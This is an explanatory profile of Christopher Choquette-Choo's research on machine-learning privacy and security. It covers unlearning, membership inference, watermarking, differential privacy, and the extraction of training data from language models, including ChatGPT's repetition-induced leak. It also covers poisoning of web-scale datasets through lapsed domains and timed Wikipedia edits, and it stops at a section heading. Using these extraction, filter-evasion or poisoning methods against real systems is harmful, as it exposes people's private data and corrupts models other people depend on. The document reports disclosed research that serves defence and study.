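# Christopher Choquette-Choo on memorization, data extraction, poisoning and model stealing

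## 2019–2023: Private training, exact unlearning and proof of ownership

Christopher A. Choquette-Choo is a computer scientist who works on the privacy and security of machine learning: what a trained model reveals about its training data, how people can attack or copy it, and which defences work. He studied Engineering Science at the University of Toronto and started research there in the CleverHans Lab, which is also part of the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research institute. His homepage then lists a residency at Google, followed by a research post on Google DeepMind's privacy and security team. A 2022 paper lists his affiliation as Google's Brain team. He has since moved to the Alignment team at OpenAI. All 29 entries under his name for 2021 to 2025 in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, have co-authors.

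Most of this work starts from the fact that trained models retain information about their training data. A model has memorized a piece of that data when its weights encode it closely enough for someone to reproduce it. Extraction means prompting the model to output memorized data. Membership inference reveals only whether a given example was in the training set, but that can still be harmful. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) describe a model trained on cancer patients' records to predict how they react to a drug. Anyone who can show that a particular person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

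Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a training process produces. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible trained models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With ε near zero, the model looks almost the same whether or not the person took part. At ε = 9 the permitted factor is about 8,100, which is a very weak formal guarantee. Engineers make ε small by adding noise during training, which lowers accuracy.

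### Unlearning by retraining less

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand the erasure of their data. Deleting a row's effect on a neural network is much harder than deleting the row from a database, because every weight update after the row's first use depends on it in some way. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) set a strict standard that training on someone's data and then unlearning it must give the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. The standard concerns distributions because training is random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Choquette-Choo was one of six student authors who contributed equally.

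Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard. It keeps each record's influence small but not zero, and a model trained with ε = 0 could learn nothing from its data. Retraining from scratch does meet it, at full price. The paper's method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), is a way of organizing training so that the provider has less to redo:

1. The provider splits the training data into shards and puts each record in exactly one of them.
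2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models share no gradients, so a record can affect only one model.
3. Inside a shard, it adds the data slice by slice: train on the first slice, save a checkpoint, train on the first two, save again, and so on.
4. When a deletion request comes in, the provider finds the record's shard and slice, goes back to the checkpoint from before that slice, and retrains from there without the record.
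5. For a prediction, all the models vote and the majority label wins.

Suppose the data is split into 20 equal shards. One deletion means retraining one model on 5% of the data. If 20 deletions arrive together, spread at random, the probability that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%, so on average about 13 shards need retraining, or 64% of the data. With 60 deletions the share is 95%, and sharding saves almost nothing. That fits the paper's rule of thumb that the speed-up disappears once requests outnumber shards by about three to one. Slicing also helps a little, making retraining for a single request at most 1.5 times faster on average.

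Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues report speed-ups over full retraining of 4.63 times on Purchase (shopping records), 2.45 times on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 1.36 times on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The speed-ups differ mostly because of the number of unlearning requests rather than the difficulty of the task. The experiments removed about the same tiny fraction of each dataset, which came to 8, 18 and 39 requests, and sharding alone would be expected to give speed-ups of 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 for those counts.

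Accuracy, however, fell more on harder tasks. On the two easier datasets the loss was under two percentage points. On ImageNet it was 19.45 points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses), because each model had too few examples of each class to learn from. Starting from a model already trained on public data recovered most of the lost accuracy. With ten shards on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the top-5 gap fell below one point. But the guarantee then covers only the data added after that starting point.

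SISA has held up reasonably well as a reference method. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes it as exact unlearning, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still builds on it to remove whole categories of data. The standard complaint, made in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024), is that simultaneous requests across many shards take a lot of computation, which is the 13-shard problem again. Bourtoule and colleagues thought real request rates were too low for this to matter much, citing Google data showing about one request per million records. Choquette-Choo later co-wrote a critique of what unlearning can do for generative AI.

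### Membership inference without confidence scores

Unlearning removes people's data from a model at their request, which leaves the question of what an outsider can find out about the data that remains. Membership inference attacks before 2020 mostly used confidence scores, the probabilities a classifier assigns to each possible answer, because classifiers tend to be more confident on their training examples. An obvious defence was to obscure the scores or return only the label.

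The label-only paper, with Choquette-Choo as first author, shows why this fails. An attacker who gets only labels can still request them for many altered copies of a photograph, such as copies shifted by a pixel, rotated a few degrees or with added noise, and check whether the predicted label changes. If it takes a large alteration to change the label, the photograph was probably in the training set.

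One can show that this works for a simple linear classifier. Such a model computes its confidence as h(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function, and the distance from x to the boundary between the two labels is σ⁻¹(h(x))/‖w‖. The distance and the confidence therefore carry the same information, and an attacker can measure the distance by finding the smallest change to x that flips the label. The authors hypothesized that something similar holds for deep networks, and in their experiments it did.

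The defence tested was MemGuard, which changes the confidence scores but never the predicted label. The table gives attack accuracy in percent, where random guessing scores 50. The "gap attack" is a trivial baseline that classifies an example as a member whenever the model labels it correctly.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Labels under noise, with or without MemGuard |
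|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Purchase | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Location | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Adult | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to guessing but had no effect on the label-based one, because it leaves labels unchanged by design. Earlier results also contained a warning sign, in that a sophisticated attack did worse than the gap attack. When that happens, the defense has hidden the information from the sophisticated attack without removing it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore recommend the gap attack as a routine check.

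Differentially private training and strong L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights) were the only defences they tried that consistently reduced the leak, including for unusual examples, which are the easiest to identify. Both made the models noticeably less accurate. When the privacy noise was low enough to recover normal accuracy, ε was above 100 and the formal guarantee meant almost nothing. The best compromise was to start with a model trained on public data and then train it privately. Data augmentation, which means training on shifted and rotated copies, improved accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% but surprisingly made one of the attacks stronger, because the model had also fitted the copies that the attacker tries.

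These results come from small, heavily overfitted models, many of them trained on only 2,500 images, and they measure average accuracy. An attacker who wants to identify particular people in the training set needs a low rate of false alarms. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found existing label-only attacks ineffective by that measure, and their own stronger attack first plants poisoned data in the training set. The boundary-distance attack also needs roughly 2,500 queries per example to match the score-based one, a weakness that *OSLO* (2024) was designed to fix. These limitations don't make MemGuard an effective defense, because hiding the scores forces an attacker to use more queries but doesn't stop the leak.

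### Proving that a model is yours

The same lab also studied model stealing, in which an attacker sends a model many inputs, collects its answers, and trains a copy on them. Choquette-Choo's early papers on the subject were about how a model's owner could recognize a copy.

One way to prove ownership of a model is to watermark it. The owner trains the model to give an odd answer to secret inputs, for example to label a "1" with a small white square in the corner as a "7", and later checks whether a suspect model does the same. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* that this fails because the network handles the secret inputs with a largely separate set of neurons. A thief who queries the model only with ordinary images never activates those neurons, so the copy lacks the watermark even if the thief made no effort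 to remove it.

Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's internal representations of watermarked and ordinary inputs together, so that the same neurons process both. A thief who copies the model's ordinary behaviour then also copies part of the watermark. In stolen copies, ordinary watermarks still triggered 5.77% of the time on average, and entangled ones 38.39%. The entangled watermark allowed an owner to claim ownership with 95% confidence in under 100 queries, and lowered accuracy by 0.81 points on average. Trying to prune it out of a stolen copy lowered that copy's accuracy by more than 40 points. Results were weaker on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, where the entangled watermark survived in only 18.74% of cases and the ordinary one in 7.83%.

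A watermark shows that one model descends from another, but not who did the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping a training log to show this. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the data and the settings, then encrypts, signs and timestamps the record. A verifier loads one checkpoint, reruns the logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Reruns never match exactly because hardware adds small random errors, so the verifier accepts any difference below a threshold. To save computation, the verifier reruns only the few largest updates in each pass through the data.

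The security argument was that a thief with only the final weights would need to invent a believable training history, and that running gradient descent backwards takes at least as much work as training. The authors wanted the scheme to settle ownership disputes and to catch workers who return false results in distributed training.

It didn't survive. Another group published the first counter-example, and then Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, did the job more thoroughly. Choquette-Choo is the fifth author, and most of the others had also worked on the original. Their cheapest forgery needs no training whatsoever:

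- Draw a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen ones and save evenly spaced points along it as "checkpoints".
- Claim a learning rate close to zero.
- When the verifier reruns a step, the weights barely move. The next fake checkpoint is also very close by, so the difference falls under the threshold and the proof passes, even if the verifier reruns every step.

A second forgery exploits the fact that the verifier reruns only the largest updates. In each pass, the thief performs a few large updates for real and fakes the rest.

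Fang and colleagues found that a threshold which shrinks with the size of the update stops all the known forgeries, but they didn't claim it would stop others. Nobody can currently prove that a thief who has the final weights can't produce a valid-looking training history with less computation than training took. They attribute this gap to open problems in the theory of how deep networks learn. Proof-of-learning's inventors, to their credit, helped to expose its weaknesses. It is best regarded as an idea that doesn't yet have a secure version.

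### Making private training cheaper

In the membership inference experiments, differential privacy was the defence with a real guarantee, but it substantially reduced model accuracy. Much of Choquette-Choo's work at Google aimed to reduce that loss.

The standard method for private training is DP-SGD. At each training step it clips every example's gradient (the direction in which that example would move the weights) to a fixed maximum length and adds fresh random noise. To get good accuracy it also relies on amplification, which means that less noise gives the same protection if nobody can tell which random batch an example fell into. But amplification requires random sampling, and real pipelines often shuffle the data once and run through it in order. In federated learning, where training runs across many people's phones, engineers have even less control over who takes part when. DP-FTRL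 avoids the need for random sampling by correlating the noise from one step to the next.

In gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, the current weights are the starting weights minus a multiple of the sum of all gradients so far. Noise in that running sum hurts the model, and correlating the noise across steps helps reduce it. For example, suppose training takes three steps and uses three independent random draws z₁, z₂ and z₃, each with variance 1. DP-SGD adds z₁, then z₂, then z₃, so the noise in the running sum has variance 1, then 2, then 3. A correlated method could instead add z₁, then z₂ − ½z₁, then z₃ − ½z₂. Each step after the first cancels half of the previous draw, so the noise in the sum after three steps is only ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃.

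There's a catch. An attacker who knows the recipe can partly undo the correlation, and an example used at step one then shows up with weights 1, ½ and ¼ across the three steps. The squares of those weights add up to about 1.31, so protecting an example that appears once takes draws with 31% more variance. Even so, correlated noise comes out ahead from the second step on:

| Variance of the noise in the running sum | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
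|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 1.64 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 1.97 |

The choice of ½ was arbitrary, and the research problem is to find the best pattern for thousands of steps. Let A be the matrix that turns a list of gradients x into running sums (ones on and below the diagonal, zeros above). Factor it as A = BC and release

$$B(Cx + z) = Ax + Bz.$$

The output is the true sums plus noise Bz. C determines how strong z must be for privacy, and B determines how much of z reaches the sums, so researchers look for the B and C that together give the smallest total error.

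Earlier researchers had solved this for a single pass through the data. In *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning*, Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2022) extended the solution to several passes, which is how people train in practice. With several passes, each example contributes repeatedly, its contributions can add up, and calculating the worst case is in general computationally intractable. The researchers avoided this problem by keeping the batches in the same order on every pass. With two batches and three passes, for instance, an example appears either at steps 1, 3 and 5 or at steps 2, 4 and 6. This restriction makes the worst case easy to calculate for the matrices that matter in practice.

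On CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, their mechanisms beat DP-SGD for ε as low as about 4, without amplification. If anything, the comparison favored DP-SGD. Choquette-Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they credited it with amplification from random sampling, even though the batches weren't randomly sampled, because earlier work had got its best results that way.

At very small ε, DP-SGD with amplification still performed better. A 2023 follow-up, again with Choquette-Choo as first author, closed that gap by using banded matrices, which correlate the noise only between nearby steps and so also allow amplification. His homepage describes the result as DP-FTRL being "strictly better than DP-SGD". Later comparisons have largely supported this. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) found the amplified banded method better than every other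 mechanism in all the settings it tested. In *Back to Square Roots* (2025), CIFAR-10 classifiers trained at ε = 9 reached 44.6% accuracy with DP-SGD and 61.8% with a newer correlated-noise scheme. In *Beyond Square Roots* (2026), newer factorizations have lower error than the banded method when the privacy requirement is strict.

Other papers from these years dealt with data held by many people or organizations. CaPC, a 2021 protocol, lets about 100 parties improve their models together without revealing their training data or the cases they ask about. By the authors' estimate, differentially private federated learning would need around a million participants. A 2022 study of secure aggregation, in which a server learns only the sum of many users' updates, cut the traffic to as little as 1.2 bits per model parameter, with a relative accuracy loss of under 4%.

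Google also used DP-FTRL to train more than twenty language models that it deployed in Gboard, its phone keyboard, according to a 2023 paper on Choquette-Choo's Google Research page. By then, all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google required one for every future launch of a Gboard neural language model.

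## 2022–2025: What language models memorize and whether it can be removed

Unlike Gboard's models, the much larger ones behind chatbots and coding assistants had no differential privacy guarantee, because private training made them noticeably worse. Developers instead used measures such as removing duplicated text from the training data, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text, and blocking output copied from the training set. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code.

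### Filters that block exact copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter filter, MemFree, to find out how much such filters can achieve (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MemFree checks whether the next token would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data, and if so makes the model pick another. It stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that occasionally flags a run it doesn't contain but never misses one it does. For the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes because it held only runs that occur repeatedly. Storing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Choquette-Choo, one of six middle authors listed in an order decided by a hash function, analyzed how MemFree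 used the Bloom filter.

MemFree blocked exact copies, but the models still reproduced memorized passages with small changes, such as a misspelled word, different spacing or "&" for "and". Copilot's own filter had the same weakness. It stopped Copilot from completing a well-known square-root routine from the video game Quake, but once the researchers had translated the variable names into French, Copilot completed the routine with French names. Later work on privacy side channels showed that a filter that blocks training text can also reveal which text was in the training set.

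Ippolito and colleagues then repeated an earlier measurement of memorization, this time including near-copies, and found up to twice as much. They defined a near-copy as a continuation scoring above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. MemFree made outputs less similar to the training text, but the BLEU score stayed at about 0.6 in models of every size from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The researchers chose the 0.75 threshold by looking at examples and warned that it could count too many cases or too few, so the doubling is a rough figure, though some copies, such as the French version of the Quake routine, are obvious without a threshold.

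### Extracting training data from ChatGPT

In 2023, estimates of how much training data a language model could leak differed widely. Researchers who prompted models with the opening of a training document found that many could reproduce about 1% of their training data word for word. But attackers don't have the training data, and the best-known real attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked whether real attacks were weak or researchers were failing to recognize what the attacks had recovered. Choquette-Choo was the seventh of ten authors.

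They began with nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output, and counted text as memorized only when 50 tokens in a row matched the training data exactly. They chose 50 to be safe, because recent news articles never shared more than half that many consecutive tokens with older web text, apart from direct quotations.

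Such copies made up between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output, depending on the model. Each model yielded between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings, compared with about 600 examples verified by hand in the earlier attack on GPT-2. The old attack had already worked, but manual checking had limited how many examples could be confirmed. On GPT-Neo 6B, the attack recovered 1,799 (36%) of the 5,010 sequences that the test with real beginnings had identified as memorized, plus 618 that this test had missed.

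For models with secret training data, the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of web text. This undercounts copying because no such collection is complete. LLaMA 65B copied 0.79% of its output, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model without a conversational style, copied 0.85%. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) copied 0.02%, the lowest rate in the study.

The low figure came from its chat training. A base model, trained only to predict text, continues whatever text it receives. A chat model treats the same text as a user's message and starts a new reply, so an attacker can't get it to continue a document just by supplying the opening. It has also learned to decline some requests. These changes affect how the model responds to a prompt without removing anything from the weights.

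Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that would make the model abandon its chat style, and found that certain highly repetitive tasks did. After a few hundred repetitions, the model stopped following the request and produced text like that in its original training data. Most of it was nonsense, but some was copied word for word. The researchers suspect that long repetition acts like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model learns to ignore all earlier text. This is still a hypothesis, but they found some support for it in LLaMA 7B, where the internal signals for repeated tokens came to resemble those for the marker that opens a document.

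Choquette-Choo and his coauthors spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 different training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. The examples included poems, passages from novels, a bitcoin address and real people's contact details. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized. They also estimated that an attacker with more money could extract hundreds of millions of 50-token strings, about a gigabyte of text. This estimate is far less certain than the count of 10,000 because it assumes that ChatGPT behaves like the much smaller GPT-Neo 6B.

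A follow-up test showed that ordinary checks could miss most memorized passages. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It produced the right ending in only 3.5% of cases, even though it had already written all of these passages in full. Given the same beginnings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. The two models had probably been fine-tuned differently, so the passages they shared must have come from their original training, and chat training had not removed them. Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers should test the base model for memorization. Outsiders couldn't do that here because OpenAI had not released it.

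They discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. As far as they knew, the attack did not work on any other production model. The attack is now mostly of historical interest, but a developer who tests only the finished chatbot can still miss the same kind of flaw.

### Counting more than one try

The usual test for memorization has another weakness. It makes a single attempt with greedy decoding, which means that the model always picks the most likely next token. Real chatbots usually pick with some randomness, and users can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. Choquette-Choo was the seventh of nine authors. If one try reproduces a passage with probability q, then n independent tries all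 fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on a single try (q = 1%), the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 tries and 90% after 230. Someone after a credit card number may well be willing to try 230 times, since there are ways to check which answer is right. Measuring q takes little computation, because q is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in the passage, and one run of the model gives all of them.

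Greedy decoding can miss even passages that are easy to extract. In one example, Pythia 12B (an open research model) had a 16.2% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage. The greedy test detected no memorization because the correct token at one position was only the second most likely, and the model's output never returned to the original text after that error.

On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, Pythia 2.8B had a greedy extraction rate of 1.3% and a maximum rate of 9.04% with unlimited tries. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. But if a service allows only a handful of tries, the greedy rate overstates how much a user will extract from Pythia 2.8B. The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B by the greedy test but less by the new one.

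With enough tries, though, a model might produce a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails from a spam dataset that Pythia hadn't seen. They counted an email as extractable if the model had a 90% chance of producing it within 500,000 tries. By that measure, they could extract 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones. This suggests that luck explains few of the Enron extractions, but the comparison is imperfect because spam and Enron's office mail are different kinds of text.

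In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), including Hayes but not Choquette-Choo, turned this rough check into a requirement. They compare each passage with unseen passages of the same kind and length, and call it memorized only if its probability is higher than a threshold set from the unseen ones. With 99 unseen passages and a permitted false-positive rate of 1%, for example, the passage must have a higher probability than all 99. On Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from its training data and 1.84% of comparable unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was therefore just predictable text.

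For longer passages (50-token endings in books), the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. So a model can memorize a passage that nobody could ever extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues now call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and a realistic number of tries is almost certain to produce it. The earlier worst-case figures, such as 9.04%, set no limit on the number of tries, so they don't measure how much a real attacker would extract.

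### What Google reported about Gemini and Gemma

Choquette-Choo says he led the privacy evaluations in the reports on Google's Gemini models and its open-weight Gemma models. These evaluations used the greedy test, which *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes as the standard metric in such reports. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's Gemma Team gave the models 50 tokens from training documents and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly or with small differences.

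Gemma 3 memorized long passages at a much lower rate than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. Near-copies were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so a check for exact copies alone would have missed nearly all of the memorization, a problem Ippolito and colleagues had warned about. An automated detector found no personal information in the memorized outputs. These results come from one attempt per passage, using greedy decoding, so they don't show what a persistent user could extract.

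Several other papers that Choquette-Choo co-wrote make such numbers harder to interpret. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed every training sample that a model had completed, retrained the model from scratch, and found that it still completed many of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had stayed in the data. Cooper and colleagues respond that training on a near-duplicate should count as training on the text, because the content was still in the training data.

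Membership inference also proved hard on language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), by Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than guessing, but in realistic settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Many of its decisions about individual texts were no more stable than a coin flip.

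An attacker who can add to the training data is more likely to succeed. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Teach LLMs to Phish* that a few dozen harmless-looking sentences can prime a model to memorize secrets, such as card numbers, that appear later in training. The attacker then extracted the secret more than 10% of the time, and in some settings up to 50%.

Two 2023 papers showed other ways that models can leak information about their training data. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues showed that membership inference can still expose a model's training data when the attacker sees only a second model trained on its outputs. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues showed that an attacker with a few samples of someone's writing can tell whether a model was fine-tuned on that person's data, even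 if those samples weren't in the fine-tuning data.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that requests to make a model forget what it shouldn't have memorized mix up two goals. One is removal, which means that the data no longer influences the model's weights. The other is suppression, which makes the model, or the system around it, less likely to output certain content. Choquette-Choo is one of the paper's eight joint first authors, out of more than thirty authors from machine learning, law and policy.

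Removal requires retraining without the data, or a method such as SISA that reduces the retraining. SISA has to be in place from the start, so it can't be added to a large model that already exists. Even perfect removal guarantees little about outputs, because models generalize. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's holiday photographs. A model could also infer a person's health status from similar people's records and a few details in the prompt, even if it had never seen that person's record. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) supports this concern with experiments in which models could often infer a seemingly removed fact from related knowledge.

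Suppression may leave the information in the model's weights. An output filter also has to detect what it blocks, so a company that wants to block pictures of Spiderman probably has to keep some information about him in its system.

Neither approach fits what the law or safety policy asks for:

- **Copyright.** US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" and whether a use is fair. No algorithm can decide either question in general, and a model that avoids everything resembling Mickey Mouse will also avoid lawful parodies and other cartoon mice.
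- **Privacy.** A deletion request needs a boundary. If someone asks a company to delete their photographs, it has to decide whether that includes family pictures or ones where they appear in the background. Removal might satisfy a complaint about consent but leave the model able to reveal the same facts.
- **Safety.** Dangerous knowledge often follows from harmless knowledge. School chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without school chemistry. Users can also put the missing information back in a prompt.

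Bogen and colleagues advise researchers to test each method against the law or policy it is meant to serve, and to assess whole systems, including filters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. They say judges and regulators should ask whether a company made reasonable efforts and should not expect perfect results. They think the technical methods are unlikely to improve much "anytime soon".

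Most later evidence supports their view of suppression. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of those authors. On the standard test, several of the methods made the model look almost as if it had never seen the two. A second language model then wrote and refined prompts to recover the facts. It succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. Microsoft Research's announcement, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), described a gap between seeming to forget information and making it resistant to recovery.

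The exact percentages are less certain than the general finding. The attack test covered 40 questions, and an automated judge counted even partial leaks as successes. When the researchers checked ten of the judge's decisions by hand, they agreed with seven. The 87.5% figure also comes from a model that had learned the facts. Because some prompts included part of the target information, the fairest baseline would be a model that had never learned them, as in Cooper and colleagues' matched comparisons.

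Anthropic researchers instead looked inside 23 models that had supposedly unlearned hacking knowledge, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some scored close to guessing on a multiple-choice test. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some suppressed answers back to the top. This is stronger evidence than clever prompting that the knowledge was still in the weights, because the questions supplied no new facts.

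Further training can undo unlearning too. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before such an attack tended to deteriorate most after it. Two of them had reduced a model's accuracy on dangerous questions almost to chance, and retraining raised it by about 27 percentage points. Outsiders can also use an unlearned model's refusals to reconstruct the questions it was supposed to forget, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes. Those questions may themselves be sensitive.

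There is some evidence that unlearning can remove information. A 2024 study by Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of a model's original accuracy by retraining it on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. But one of its four datasets, made of random birthdays, had an error. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports that the attack recovered nothing on the corrected version, and warns that invented facts may be an unreliable test of unlearning. Gupta and colleagues also used invented facts, although the birthday result suggests that these are easier to remove than real ones. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, only 40–47% of the seemingly recovered answers looked genuine on a closer reading. The rest were garbled or had contradictory reasoning.

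The most optimistic result comes from the University of Maryland. TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory* describes a method that uses a checkpoint saved earlier in training to work out how the unwanted data changed the weights, then subtracts that change. The method consistently removed the targeted information on two standard benchmarks. One was TOFU, a set of invented authors. Gupta and colleagues' four methods had also appeared successful on TOFU until they were tested with attacks.

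## 2023–2025: Poisoned web data, model stealing and adversarial inputs

Panda and colleagues' phishing attack works only if the attacker can get sentences into the training data. Hundreds of papers on data poisoning had made the same kind of assumption. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that ten popular image datasets and Wikipedia were open to attack by someone with little money and no inside access. Choquette-Choo was the third of nine authors.

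### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Large image datasets are often lists of links with captions, because distributing the pictures themselves is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. LAION-400M, a 2021 dataset of about 400 million captioned images, works this way. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images from the original websites, which may have changed since the list was made. If an owner lets a domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because later users get different pictures from the ones the dataset's makers saw.

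At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05%. A newer dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

The researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset, answered every image request with an error page and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. An attacker can't edit the captions, so the researchers picked images whose captions already suited the attack. The poisoned model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture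 as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried this and found none.

Wikipedia calls for a different attack, since its editors often revert vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, not on the live site, and a bad edit that is live at the moment of copying stays in that snapshot for good. The copying software took nearly a day to work through the English articles, in a fixed order and at a steady speed. If it started the last snapshot at time s and reached an article at time t, then in the next snapshot, starting at s′, it would reach the same article at about

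$$t' \approx s' + (t - s).$$

These predictions were mostly right to within about 30 minutes, and roughly a third of reverts took more than an hour. From these two figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were more vulnerable, the worst at 25.3%. All of these figures come from past editing records, as the researchers made no edits themselves. An attacker who targeted the whole encyclopedia would also run into account blocks and rate limits, so a few hundred chosen articles would be a much more realistic target.

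The researchers warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets, and proposed a defence against each attack. When a dataset is a list of links, its maintainer can publish a checksum for each image, a short code computed from the image's bytes that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Six datasets now include checksums, and the team added an option to check them to the most popular download tool.

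Checksums also reject harmless changes, such as when a website resizes or re-encodes a picture. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. Requiring a match would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images. A looser check could tolerate small changes, but attackers can craft pictures that pass it. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still came without checksums.

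For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order. Vandalism lasts about 2.5 hours on average, so if the copying takes 24 hours, a randomly timed edit misses the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Neither measure stops someone who repeats the edit from many accounts, or whose edits look fine to a human reader. The measures also wouldn't work for Common Crawl, the general web archive that supplies most of the text for many language models, because nobody reviews its pages and they have no trusted original for comparison.

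### How little poison is enough

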